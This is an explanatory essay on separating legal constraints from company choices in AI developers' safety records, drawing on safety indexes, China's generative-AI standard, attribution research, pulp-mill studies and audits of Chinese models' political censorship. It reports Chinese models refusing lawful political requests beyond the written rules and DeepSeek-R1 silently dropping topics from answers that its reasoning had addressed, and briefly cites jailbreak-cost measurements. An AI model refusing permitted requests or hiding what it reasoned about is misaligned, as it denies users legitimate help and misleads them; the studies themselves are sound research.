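# National regulation and AI developers' safety priorities: telling legal constraints from company choices

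## What the question is and which laws are involved

Companies that build advanced AI systems are subject to national laws on what their products may output, how they handle data and whom they may supply. These laws differ considerably between China, the European Union and the United States. The companies' safety records also differ, and people who compare them disagree about how much a poor record is due to the law and how much to the company's own choices.

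The disagreement is hard to settle because companies under the same law can differ widely in their safety practices. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), seven outside experts graded nine developers on these practices. Anthropic came first, while xAI, which works under the same American law, failed. DeepSeek of China and Mistral of France also failed, and Mistral came last even though the EU is a leader in regulating AI safety.

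The law may still have affected the grades. The Future of Life Institute also writes that DeepSeek's rating "largely reflects the Chinese regulatory environment rather than independent safety leadership", which suggests that much of the little credit DeepSeek earned came from rules it had to follow. Mistral told the news agency AFP that the grading did not suit its way of developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. So the three companies may have received the same grade, each for a different reason. The grades are also based mostly on public information, which the Institute concedes makes it hard to tell poor disclosure from poor practice.

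### Constraints and priorities

A constraint is a limit on what a developer can do, or a burden attached to doing it, that the developer did not set and cannot remove alone. For example, a Chinese developer is under a constraint if it trains its chatbot to avoid the subject of Taiwan because the regulator insists on it. A priority is the weight a developer gives to safety against speed, revenue or other aims where the law leaves it a choice. An American developer reveals a priority if it releases a model before its testers have finished, when no rule requires or forbids doing so.

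Legal constraints and company choices are not always easy to separate, because companies help to write the rules. The preface to a Chinese national standard, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (translated by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, 2026), lists some forty drafting organisations, including DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Baidu. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes how Baidu and other large firms quietly lobbied in 2023 to soften an earlier draft regulation on generative AI, and the final version was milder. The rules still count as constraints, because none of these companies could repeal them alone. But a company that helped to draft a requirement is poorly placed to describe it as simply imposed from outside. When any developer blames the law for a weak safety record, that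 explanation needs to be checked.

### The safety practices in dispute

Most of the argument concerns a few practices. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could help with serious harm, such as a cyberattack or a biological weapon, or could escape human control. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which of these risks it tests for and what it will do if they appear. By June 2026, five of the nine graded companies had published a safety framework, and all five were American-owned. The other four, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Z.ai and Mistral, had not.

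Three of those four are Chinese, which fits earlier research. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) cites a review of more than 40 Chinese and American policy documents, which found that American labs define and test for dangerous capabilities, while Chinese labs acknowledge the practice but have not systematically adopted it. However, Mistral also lacks a framework, which is a reason to doubt that Chinese law is the whole explanation.

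A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model answer a request that its developer trained it to refuse. In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI measured how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four leading models reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks, while xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300. All four models come from American companies, so a difference in national law can hardly explain the gap.

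How a company releases a model also affects what a law can reach. A hosted service gives people access through the developer's own website, app or programming interface, where the developer can add filters and cut off abusers. An open-weight model has trained parameters that anyone can download, run and modify. Mistral and the three Chinese companies release open-weight models, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI keep their leading models closed. The Chinese standard applies to organisations that offer generative AI to the public through an interface, which describes a hosted service. Neither the standard nor the developer can do much to constrain someone abroad who runs a downloaded copy. That copy doesn't include the filters on the developer's servers, but it keeps whatever training built into the parameters, at least until someone modifies them.

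### Four positions a law can take

For each of these practices, a law can require it, forbid it, raise or lower its cost, or leave the choice to the developer.

The Chinese standard requires at least 90 percent of a model's sampled answers to be free of 31 listed risks. The requirement may be weaker in practice than on paper. CSET considers it unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given the fierce competition among Chinese developers.

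Less obviously, a law can forbid a safety practice, as British criminal law did. Making or possessing child sexual abuse images is a crime, so developers could not test whether their models would produce them, as the UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) explains. In November 2025 the government proposed a defence for testers. Under the proposal, set out in the government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025), ministers must first authorise the testing by regulations. The bill containing the proposal became law on 29 April 2026, according to SHLA's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a briefing for practitioners. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-generated child sexual abuse* (2026) welcomed the plan but objected that permitting such tests "is not the same as requiring them". Authorisation makes testing legal but optional, and a legal duty to test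 would be a further step. A developer's failure to test can reveal something about its priorities only once testing is authorised.

More often the law makes a practice harder or easier. According to Singer and Sheehan, China has directed its leading AI researchers to avoid travel to the United States, and some DeepSeek employees have reportedly surrendered their passports. Orders like these don't forbid any safety test, but they make it harder to work with safety researchers abroad. The national standard makes some safety work easier, because an appendix sets out reference methods for safety assessment and a developer need not devise its own from scratch.

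Chinese law has left developers the most choice in frontier safety, meaning protection against extreme harm from the most capable models. The country's first national standards on AI security covered only current harms, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. A later government-backed framework covers weapons and loss of human control but is not binding (Sheehan and Singer, 2025, *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*). A developer could therefore skip dangerous-capability evaluations without breaching either. That freedom has since begun to narrow. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a September 2026 Reuters report in the Tribune, describes rules issued in May that require developers to get better at detecting and blocking misbehaviour by AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with some independence. A mandatory national standard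 for agents is in preparation.

A country's law can take all four positions at once towards different practices, so the claim that Chinese, American or European developers "are constrained" cannot be tested until someone names the practice.

### Limiting conduct and changing values

People who blame regulation for a company's safety record may mean that the law limits what developers can do, or that it changes what developers care about over the years. Writers often treat these as one claim, but they need different evidence.

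One can check a claim that a rule limits a company by reading the rule and asking whether the practice was open to the company. A change in the company's values is harder to trace. Singer and Sheehan suggest how such a change might happen in China. They write that many AI companies there had fairly wide latitude over frontier safety, but that as the leadership pays closer attention, companies may hesitate to depart from norms the party has only implied. Companies could then act differently even if no law changed. The experts on the Future of Life Institute's panel criticised something related when they described Chinese developers' reliance on government guidance as "complete passivity".

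Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the company defers in this way because it has absorbed deference as a value or because it sensibly fears officials. The difference matters in practice because the deference should outlast the pressure only if it is an absorbed value.

Western companies raise the same difficulty. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the EU and in American states. The companies might not have written these documents without the deadlines, and preparing to meet the deadlines may also have given safety staff more influence over decisions. The published frameworks would look much the same whether or not safety staff gained influence.

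### Content, data and security law

Censorship and content rules govern what a model may output. Sheehan and Singer identify control over politically sensitive content as the core driver of China's binding AI rules. Developers there must also file a model with the internet regulator before launching it, according to the China Media Project, which researches Chinese media. EU law concentrates on illegal content and on online platforms' duties to deal with it. In the United States, constitutional protection of speech leaves the government little power to dictate lawful output, though criminal law still applies to material such as child sexual abuse images. Chinese developers therefore have to work on how their models answer political questions, while foreign rivals can put that effort elsewhere. Determining whether this reduces their work on refusing requests for, say, weapon instructions requires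 evidence beyond the rules themselves.

Data law covers the protection of personal data and the state's access to data that companies hold. The EU has one general data-protection law, which national authorities enforce, while the United States has relied on a mix of sector rules and state laws. China's rules on personal data are demanding on paper. The national standard, for instance, calls for people's consent before their information goes into training data. But Singer and Sheehan describe a planned digital identity scheme that would reduce companies' access to user information and give the government larger, more centralised stores of it. American and European authorities can also compel disclosure, though companies there generally have more room to contest the demand in court. Data law can hinder safety work as well as support it, because a developer that scans conversations for signs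 of misuse is also processing personal data.

Security law includes export controls, secrecy and military procurement. American export controls restrict the advanced chips that Chinese developers can buy, and they have also affected American developers. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 model within days of its public release. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* that OpenAI limited the first preview of GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at the government's request. Procurement works differently because a company can turn a customer down. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model and lost the contract. Secrecy matters more in China, where DeepSeek employees reportedly gave up their passports because they had access to information that could count as state secrets.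 In the EU, member states remain largely responsible for defence and national security, but there are common rules on exports of goods with both civilian and military uses.

### The word *anquan*

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, which also complicates comparisons with China. In English, as Zhao (2026) explains in *Not All Anquan Is the Same*, safety concerns harm that a system does to its surroundings, and security concerns harm that threats in the surroundings do to the system. Zhao argues that Chinese engineers know the difference but lack a convenient way to mark it in titles, standards and checklists, and proposes using another word, *anbao*, for security. According to the Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025), English is one of the few languages that separate the two ideas.

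English versions of China's national standard disagree on whether to call its subject "security" or "safety". The drafters used "security" in their English title, and ChinaTalk's *China’s GenAI Content Security Standard* does the same. CSET chose "safety" for its translation, reasoning that the text deals mainly with accidents and unforeseen problems and less with deliberate abuse. A reader could easily take one document for two, and would not guess from either word that the standard's list of 31 risks begins with violations of "core socialist values".

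Specialists disagree about what *anquan* means in the pledge on AI *anquan* that seventeen Chinese companies signed in December 2024. Scott Singer saw a strong similarity between the pledge and international thinking about catastrophic risk. The China Media Project objects that ten of the signatories had contributed to the national standard, and infers that the pledge, too, probably puts political security first. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since a company can contribute to a censorship standard and also worry about biological weapons. Brian Tse, head of the research group Concordia AI, told Reuters that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but differ over how these are "framed and prioritised".

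Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, tried to measure such differences. They collected official policy texts from 2023 to 2025 and calculated which words appear near "safety" or *anquan* more often than chance would predict. The most closely associated word was "health" in the EU texts, "robustness" in the American ones and "stability" in the Chinese ones. The American texts include an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025, so the finding is a weak guide to current American policy, and word associations show nothing about enforcement. The finding is still a good reason to distrust any simple count of "safety measures" across the three jurisdictions. A Chinese developer can do a lot of required *anquan* work without testing whether its model would help someone make a nerve agent.

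## How to tell a legal constraint from a company's choice

A small model shows why one look at a company's safety record cannot settle how much of it is due to the law. Suppose a company chooses an amount of safety effort, s, such as hours of testing. It gains w·ln(s) from that effort, where w is the weight it gives to safety and ln is the natural logarithm. The logarithm means that each extra hour adds less than the one before. The effort costs c·s, where c is the cost per hour under the laws that apply to the company, including delay and legal risk as well as money. The company picks s to make

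w·ln(s) − c·s

as large as possible. A little more effort brings a gain of w/s per hour, so the company keeps adding effort until w/s has fallen to c. That gives s = w/c.

An outsider who sees s = 2 learns only that w is twice c. The record is the same for a company that cares little about safety under an easy law (w = 2, c = 1) and one that cares three times as much under a hard law (w = 6, c = 3).

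Comparing a company across laws, or companies under the same law, can separate legal constraints from company choices. Suppose company A shows s = 2 under law 1 and s = 4 under law 2. If A gives safety the same weight under both laws, effort must cost twice as much under law 1. Suppose company B shows s = 6 under law 1. If B faces the same costs there as A, it gives safety three times as much weight as A does.

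The model also predicts that B would show s = 12 under law 2. Someone who compared A under law 1 with B under law 2 would therefore see a sixfold gap, with a factor of two from the law and a factor of three from priorities. Because these factors multiply, it is hard to say how many of the ten units of difference come from the law. The change in law has a larger absolute effect on the company that cares more about safety, so moving A to law 2 would add two units, while moving B to law 1 would remove six.

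Each of these inferences depends on an assumption. If a law gradually changes what a company cares about, A's weight is no longer the same in both places, and we cannot infer the cost of effort from its two records alone.

### What a legal floor hides

Many laws also set a floor, m, on safety effort. A company that would have done more than m carries on as before, while one that would have done less does exactly m, because the burden of any further effort would outweigh the benefit to the company. So s = max(m, w/c).

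Suppose law 1 sets a floor of 4, with c = 1. Company A (w = 2) would have chosen 2 and now does 4. A company that hardly cares about safety (w = 0.1) also does 4. An outsider who sees a company do 4 can conclude only that its w is at most 4. B (w = 6) still does 6, so an outsider who knows the cost can work out its weight exactly. A ban instead lowers every law-abiding company to 0, including those that would have done the most.

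### How observers misjudge constrained behaviour

People often infer attitudes from a single act even when they know that somebody else dictated it. Jones and Harris (1967), in *The Attribution of Attitudes*, gave 51 students at Duke University a short essay on Fidel Castro's Cuba, supposedly another student's exam answer. Some learned that the exam question required the writer to take a particular side, and others that the writer had chosen the side. The students then estimated the writer's true opinion on a scale from 10 (strongly against Castro) to 70 (strongly in favour).

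When writers chose their own position, readers rated their support for Castro at 59.62 for the pro-Castro essay and 17.38 for the anti-Castro essay, a gap of about 42 points. When the position was assigned, the ratings were 44.10 and 22.87, still 21 points apart, although an assigned essay should be weak evidence of its writer's opinion. Readers allowed for the assignment, but only enough to shrink the gap by about half.

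A second experiment, with drafts of debate speeches, gave similar results. Readers of the assigned pro-Castro speech understood the constraint, rating the speaker's freedom at 2.08 on a scale where 7 meant complete freedom. Their estimates of the speaker's views also tended to follow their own views of Castro, but this pattern came from only seven people and did not appear among readers who had first written an assigned speech themselves. Jones and Harris considered whether the readers' inference might have been reasonable, since a debater could have refused the assignment and a convincing argument for Castro might suggest some sympathy with him.

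Observers tend to give too much weight to a person's character and too little to the situation, a tendency the psychologist Lee Ross named the fundamental attribution error in 1977. In *Social Roles, Social Control, and Biases in Social-Perception Processes* (Ross, Amabile and Steinmetz, 1977), one participant wrote difficult quiz questions and another tried to answer them. People who judged the pair made too little allowance for the questioner's advantage. An Australian replication, *Social roles, social norms, and Self-presentation in the quiz effect* (1996), offers another explanation, that contestants rate the questioner as cleverer out of modesty.

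Researchers have replicated the essay result for over 30 years, mostly with American college students, according to Carleton College's *Factors Possibly Contributing to Findings of Correspondence Bias*. Jones writes in *The rocky road from acts to dispositions* that the error can disappear when the constraint is extreme or when people are told to consider the situation.

These experiments concern individuals, so applying them to companies takes some extrapolation. But an observer who hears a Chinese chatbot repeat the official position on Taiwan and concludes that its developer believes it is reasoning much as the Duke students did. Observers can also make the opposite mistake because, as an explainer from the Goethe-Institut points out, people who explain bad actions by their context are not always right. Companies, unlike the imaginary essay writers, also have a reason to exaggerate how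 little choice they had.

### Seven tests

The easiest test is to read the rule that a company blames. If the rule forbids the missing safety practice or makes it much more expensive, that supports the company's account. If it does neither, the company probably had a choice. But the written rule can mislead, because officials may not enforce it or may give unpublished instructions. Both possibilities make political censorship in Chinese models harder to study.

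A same-company comparison looks at one company's conduct under different laws, as with company A in the model. Constraint is the better explanation if the company does badly only under the law it blames, and choice is the better one if it does equally badly elsewhere. If a company behaves well only where a law requires it, the good conduct is due to the law, but the company is responsible for its bad conduct elsewhere, since it has shown that it can do better. The country-by-country blocking of sexualised images from xAI's Grok raises this issue. The comparison can mislead when a company builds one product for every market, because the strictest law may then shape its conduct everywhere, and an outsider may mistake the uniform result for a company principle.

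A same-law comparison looks at different companies subject to the same law. If they all fall short in the same way, the law is a plausible cause, although a shared industry habit could also explain it. If some do well, the law evidently allows it. That doesn't prove the others care less, because smaller companies may face higher costs and regulators may treat companies differently. For example, DeepSeek's weak refusal of dangerous requests can be compared with how its Chinese rivals respond, and the European data-protection orders against ChatGPT and DeepSeek allow a comparison between companies from different countries.

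An observer can also check whether a company's conduct changed soon after a rule did, which suggests constraint, or while the rules stayed the same, which suggests choice. This is why the timing of DeepSeek's December 2026 policy matters. The method works badly when companies act before a rule takes effect, as they may have done with the EU and California rules on frontier developers. An observer who treats any change before that date as voluntary would mistake early compliance for choice. A scandal or a new model around the same time can also cause a change that looks like a response to the law.

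Researchers can also compare an open-weight model's hosted service with its downloaded weights. If the model avoids a political topic only on the developer's own website, the developer has probably added a filter to satisfy the rules for hosted services. If the downloaded copy avoids the topic too, the developer trained the avoidance into the model and released it to people whom those rules may not cover, which looks more like a choice. This inference is weak, though, because training a separate version for release abroad costs money, and someone else may have modified the downloaded copy.

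Doing more than the law requires is evidence of a company's priorities, for the reason given in the model. Doing exactly the minimum is much weaker evidence, because the company might have done almost any amount less without the law. Exceeding the minimum is stronger evidence when it is expensive, as with Anthropic's lost Pentagon contract. But a company may also exceed the minimum to avoid breaching it by accident, or because its customers insist.

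Finally, lobbying records show what a company wanted the law to be. A company that fought the rule it now blames has a more credible complaint than one that asked for it. And a company that fought a rule requiring every competitor to do some safety work can't easily say that competition forced it to skip that work. This test applies to American developers that weakened their pause commitments. But lobbying is ambiguous evidence, since a company may oppose a clumsy bill whose aim it shares, or support a minimum standard that requires nothing new of it and burdens its rivals. Much lobbying also leaves no public record.

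### Pulp mills under five sets of rules

In *Explaining Corporate Environmental Performance* (2003), Kagan, Gunningham and Thornton ran several of these tests on an older industry. They studied 14 pulp mills with comparable technology in British Columbia, Washington, Georgia, New Zealand and Australia, interviewing managers and collecting water-pollution figures for 1998 and 1999. One of their main measures was biological oxygen demand (BOD), which indicates how much organic waste a mill discharges.

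American regulators had a reputation for harsher enforcement. One company with mills in both countries contrasted an "enforcement frenzy" in the United States with a more cooperative approach in Canada. Yet average BOD did not differ significantly between jurisdictions, and performance varied more within them than across them, which suggests that enforcement did not explain the differences between mills. In Washington alone, discharges ranged from 1,271 kg a day at one mill to an estimated 4,726 kg at another. Nine American and Canadian mills discharged on average 38 percent of the BOD that their permits allowed.

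Management style predicted pollution much better. Before analysing the pollution figures, the researchers used interviews to rank each mill's managers by commitment to environmental goals. The ranking had a correlation of 0.76 with BOD, where 1 would be a perfect match. Mills run by "True Believers" averaged 1,288 kg a day, compared with 4,726 kg at the Washington mill, the only one run by a full "Reluctant Complier".

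The two Washington mills weaken this evidence for choice, because they suggest that a difference between companies under the same law may still reflect a constraint outside the law. The cleaner mill stood in full view of a city with active environmental groups, and its environmental manager met with their members two or three times a month. The dirtier mill was the main employer in a small, remote town. Its owner had more money than the cleaner mill's, so lack of money does not explain the gap. Kagan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to community pressure. A related article, *Social license and environmental protection*, calls such expectations a "social license", which can constrain a company whether or not the expectations are in any law. Managers also mattered, since the cleaner mill became open to local activists only after its management changed.

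Regulation may have achieved a lot even where jurisdictions show no difference, and comparing companies under the same law cannot detect an effect that they all share. British Columbia's 22 mills cut BOD per ton of pulp by 91 percent between 1990 and 1999. Kagan and colleagues credit the industry's largest reductions to expensive equipment that regulation had pushed mills to buy, often before the rules took effect.

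Timing could also have misled an observer about which law worked better. The United States made mills install secondary wastewater treatment in the 1970s, while British Columbia's coastal mills didn't have to until the 1990s. By 1998 the Canadian mills therefore had newer equipment and, on average, lower biochemical oxygen demand (BOD) in their wastewater, so a comparison from that year alone would have favoured the jurisdiction that regulated later.

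The sample was small, and the researchers had chosen some of the mills for their good or bad reputations. They had BOD figures for only two to four mills in each jurisdiction they could compare, too few for a regression that might have separated the causes. Finding no difference between jurisdictions is therefore only weak evidence that there was none. Mills whose owners had earned higher profit margins in the early 1990s also tended to have more committed managers by the end of the decade, so earlier wealth may explain part of what looks like priority.

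### Corporate social performance in 42 countries

The pulp mills all operated in rich democracies whose pollution standards had grown more alike. National differences may matter more between countries whose institutions differ more, such as China and the United States. *What Drives Corporate Social Performance?* (Ioannou and Serafeim, 2012) covered a wider range of countries, using environmental and social scores for listed companies in 42 countries from 2002 to 2008, a total of 12,764 yearly observations.

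Differences between companies accounted for 70 percent of the variation that the study's method could explain, compared with 17 percent for countries, 11 percent for industries and 2 percent for years. Among the five largest companies in each country, the country share rose to 35 percent and the company share fell to 55 percent. These large companies are more comparable to Google or Alibaba than to a start-up such as Mistral.

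The 17 percent and 70 percent figures do not separate the effect of law from the effect of choice. Ioannou and Serafeim count culture, trade unions and level of corruption among a country's institutions, and low corruption had the largest estimated effect of all. Some laws seemed to work against social performance. Companies in countries with relatively weak pro-competition laws scored almost 20 percent higher than those in countries with relatively strong ones. The 70 percent covers all differences between companies, including size and profits.

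For 200 multinationals, the researchers could estimate the influence of both the home country and the foreign countries where each company operated. Home institutions still mattered after the researchers accounted for foreign ones. Oddly, companies scored higher when they operated in more corrupt foreign countries, perhaps because a good record helped them attract honest business partners. So a company may raise its standards abroad for reasons other than stricter law there.

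The scores have a problem similar to one in the AI Safety Index. They come from public information, so companies in countries that require more disclosure may look more responsible without behaving any better. Companies can also adopt policies mainly to improve their scores, although the researchers thought this unlikely to matter much because the scores also drew on news reports and other outside sources. The study also treats national institutions as given, though companies may help shape them. *Retrospective* (Ioannou and Serafeim, 2023) describes the evidence as "consistent with" a significant national effect, which is about as much as this design can support.

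### Other explanations to rule out

Wealth is the most obvious rival explanation for differences between AI developers. In the model, B's effort under law 1 was three times A's. That could mean that B cared three times as much, or that the two companies cared equally but B was richer and each hour of testing cost it a third as much.

American export controls on chips make computing power scarcer in China, and safety testing needs computing power. A Chinese developer that is short of chips is therefore under a legal constraint, but one imposed by American law rather than Chinese regulation. The developer still has to decide how much of its limited computing power to devote to safety.

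The language of a test can distort measurements of a developer's safety effort. If a developer concentrates its safety training on Chinese and outsiders test the model in English, they may underestimate that effort. They may also underestimate an American developer's effort if they test its model in Chinese.

Companies respond to how strictly rules are enforced and to rules they expect, so checking only the rules in force on a given day would miss part of the law's effect. A demanding rule adds little to a company's costs if officials rarely enforce it, and a company can change its plans in anticipation of a rule that does not yet exist.

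Companies also choose where to operate, and this can reverse the apparent effect of a law. Suppose law 1 has its floor of 4, and A withdraws to law 2 to escape the higher costs. B stays because it would exceed the floor anyway. An observer would find an effort of 6 under law 1 and 4 under law 2, and might conclude that law 1 makes companies more careful. But A would do 4 under either law and B would do 12 under law 2, so neither company does more under law 1 than it would under law 2.

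## Political censorship in Chinese models

Political censorship is the clearest case of Chinese law limiting what a developer's model can say, but the rules leave developers a good deal of choice. They don't require a model to refuse political questions in general, and they may not apply to a copy downloaded in another country.

### The Interim Measures

In July 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, and six other government bodies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services. The Measures, which took effect on 15 August, cover services that offer generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. They exempt research and development, as well as business and industrial uses that do not serve the public there. As the Measures are written, a Chinese company could offer an uncensored model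 without breaching them if all its customers were abroad, though other Chinese laws on forbidden content might still apply.

*Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) sets out the main duties. Article 4 requires generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibits content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. Under Article 17, a provider whose service could shape public opinion or mobilise people must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the CAC before launch. Developers completed 238 such filings in 2024, and the total had reached 663 models by December 2025, according to *Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China's AI-Generated Content Regulations* (Cui, Fang and colleagues, 2026). Article 21 punishes violations under existing laws, including cybersecurity and data laws,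 and the CAC can fine companies or shut them down.

The CAC enforces these rules. After a campaign from April to July 2025, it reported that the developer Baichuan had stopped using questionable data sources and that other companies had become better at blocking politically sensitive content. That report is the regulator's own publicity, but Pan and Xu also cite a Carnegie Endowment account of CAC teams auditing models, with a strong focus on politically sensitive questions.

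### The national standard, step by step

The detailed numbers come from the national standard GB/T 45654-2025, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), issued by the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China. The standard, which took effect on 1 November 2025, grew out of TC260-003, a February 2024 technical document that CSET also translated.

The standard is based on a list of 31 risks. Eight are classed as violations of core socialist values, a category that includes inciting people to overthrow the socialist system but also pornography and false information. Nine are forms of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and seven are violations of other people's rights, including privacy. The last two are inaccurate and useless answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

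Developers must then check their training data. They sample each source before and after collecting from it, and reject it if more than 5 percent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". They filter whatever remains. In the assessment, someone checks at least 4,000 items of each type of data by hand, and at least 96 percent must be clean.

The reference methods also call for the developer to keep a library of at least 10,000 keywords and update it weekly. The library should include at least 200 keywords for each of the eight core-values risks and 100 for each form of discrimination. The developer tests the model itself with three banks of questions, which it updates monthly.

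| Question bank | Minimum size | What it must cover | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| General output questions | 2,000 | All 31 risks | At least 90% of sampled answers contain none of the risks |
| Questions to refuse | 500 | The 17 core-values and discrimination risks | The model refuses at least 95% |
| Questions to answer | 500 | China's political system, beliefs, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects | The model refuses no more than 5% |

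The requirement in the last row limits how far a developer can blame the law for a model's refusals. Under the standard, a model should refuse obviously extreme questions and obvious attempts to draw out illegal content, and answer everything else. A model that refused to discuss Chinese politics at all would fail. But a forbidden answer can bring a penalty under the Measures, while an unnecessary refusal is unlikely to cause the developer any trouble, so a cautious developer has reason to refuse more than it must.

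Judging by the minimum numbers of questions, the refusal test is the one that makes political censorship hard to avoid. Three of the 31 risks are plainly political: inciting subversion, endangering national security or the national image, and inciting separatism or undermining unity. At the minimum of 50 questions per risk, they make up 150 of the 2,000 general questions, or 7.5 percent, so a model could fail all of them and still pass with 92.5 percent. In the refusal test, the minimum is 20 questions per risk, so they make up 60 of 500, or 12 percent. A model that answered them all would refuse at most 88 percent and fail.

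### How a voluntary standard becomes binding

The "T" in GB/T marks a recommended standard, and the catalogue entry *GB/T 45654-2025* on a standards website lists it as one. But according to its introduction, the standard supports filing, testing and evaluation. A company can't legally launch a public chatbot without filing, and officials need criteria for judging the application, so following the standard is the obvious way to get a product approved.

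How strictly officials apply each number is less clear. China has also become slower to publish its standards, according to CSET's *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (2025). Two companion standards, on data annotation and on training data, were final in April 2025, but by December CSET had found no public copy of either final text. Outsiders therefore cannot always compare a company's conduct with the rules.

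### How Chinese models answer political questions

Pan and Xu asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics, repeating each question 100 times. They drew the questions from censored events, blocked Wikipedia pages and human rights reports. When asked in Chinese, Baichuan's model refused 60 percent of the time, DeepSeek about 36 percent, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. No American model refused more than 2.8 percent of the time. Some answers were also false. For example, one Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist.

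Pan and Xu found more refusals in Chinese than in English, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. This suggests that Chinese models don't refuse simply because their training data, much of it from a censored internet, lacks the answers. If that were the reason, they should refuse far more in Chinese than in English. The gap between Chinese and American models also shrank on 30 less sensitive questions, which suggests that the Chinese models are not just worse at answering questions in general.

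The study also allows a rough before-and-after comparison. The ChatGLM version dated from before the Measures took effect and refused least of the four Chinese models, while American models hardly changed over the same period. This pattern is consistent with the law having increased refusals, but the evidence comes from one early model, whose academic origins could also explain why it refused less. Pan and Xu do not claim to have shown that regulation caused the refusals.

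For *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026), Liu, Yu and colleagues wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity. They set each request in China, in a foreign democracy and in an invented place, changing only the city names and the word for the government. Four Chinese models (DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi and Qwen) refused 86.1 percent of the requests set in China, 24.0 percent of those set in foreign democracies and 28.5 percent of those set in invented places. For example, Kimi gave detailed advice on organising a petition in a Canadian city but refused when the cities were Chinese. In *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025), Qwen 2.5 similarly refused a query sensitive in China but answered one sensitive in France.

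General caution can't produce a gap of 62 percentage points between otherwise identical requests. The refusals also fit earlier research on Chinese internet censorship, which found that censors worry more about people organising than complaining. The Chinese models refused 59.7 percent of requests that involved mobilising others and 32.6 percent of those that only expressed an opinion. They even refused 53.7 percent of requests to mobilise people in support of the government.

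Some of these refusals seem to go beyond the written rules. None of the 31 risks mentions lawful pro-government rallies, and Chinese officials have little obvious reason to care about a petition in an invented town. The Chinese models also refused 42 percent of requests that criticised a government without trying to mobilise anyone. When Liu and colleagues asked the models to classify such requests instead of fulfilling them, the three that always cooperated correctly labelled 95.2 percent as not mobilising anyone. So the models often refused both criticism and mobilisation even though they could distinguish between them.

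This excess is at least partly the developers' choice, but it doesn't show that they value censorship for its own sake. They may be guessing at unwritten limits, and they are penalized only for censoring too little. Liu and colleagues say their design also can't rule out spillover from ordinary safety training or the influence of state media in the training data.

### Differences between companies under the same rules

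Chinese models censor to different extents, which suggests that the law doesn't determine everything. Pan and Xu found that Baichuan refused six times as often as ChatGLM. Without ChatGLM, which predates the Measures, refusal rates still range from 32 to 60 percent. Some of this variation may reflect the models' ages and abilities, since the study tested DeepSeek in 2025 and the others in 2023.

Cui and colleagues compared 20 models using 2,303 questions in Chinese. Most of the questions came from a test suite by Fudan University and the China Electronics Standardization Institute, both of which helped draft the national standard. Three AI judges, corrected by legal experts, decided whether the answers complied with Chinese content rules. Alibaba's Qwen3 complied 98.0 percent of the time and Kimi K2 96.8 percent. The rates were lower for an older, smaller DeepSeek model (86.4 percent) and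 for Yi-34B (73.2 percent), which came out before the 2024 technical document.

Five of the eleven non-Chinese models also met the compliance threshold. Claude 4.5 scored 98.3 percent, slightly above Qwen3. American developers also train their models to avoid most of the 31 risks, such as discrimination and invasions of privacy. The gap between Chinese and other models was widest on core socialist values and the Chinese constitution, where a company has little reason to comply unless it answers to Chinese officials. The benchmark is not the CAC's own test, so a high score does not mean that Claude could pass a Chinese filing.

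Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures and measured how favourable the descriptions were. Among Chinese models, they found a division between those focused on the domestic market and those focused on international users. A Chinese developer's choice of market thus seems to correlate with its model's political outlook, even though all Chinese developers answer to the same regulator at home.

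### Hosted and downloaded models

Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, tested DeepSeek-R1 through DeepSeek's own API. They asked it in Chinese to comment on 646 topics that censored articles had covered. R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, so they could compare the two. Twelve topics, or 1.9 percent, produced no reply, and for four of these the API returned the error "Content Exists Risk". On another 72 topics, about 11 percent, the reasoning contained keywords from the topic but the final answer contained none. None of 20 politically neutral comparison topics showed either pattern. Counting keywords is a crude measure, since an answer can address a topic in other words, but it detects evasions that a count of refusals would miss.

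The error messages appear to come from a filter on DeepSeek's servers, but much of R1's censorship is in the model itself. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected 10,030 questions that R1 censored and that three American models treated as harmless. R1 usually skipped its reasoning and gave a standard passage praising China's position. In a separate test with 30 new questions on each of 96 sensitive subjects, it censored all 30 questions on 66 of the subjects. Naseh and colleagues say R1 is the first model they know of that still censors political topics this way when run on a user's own computer.

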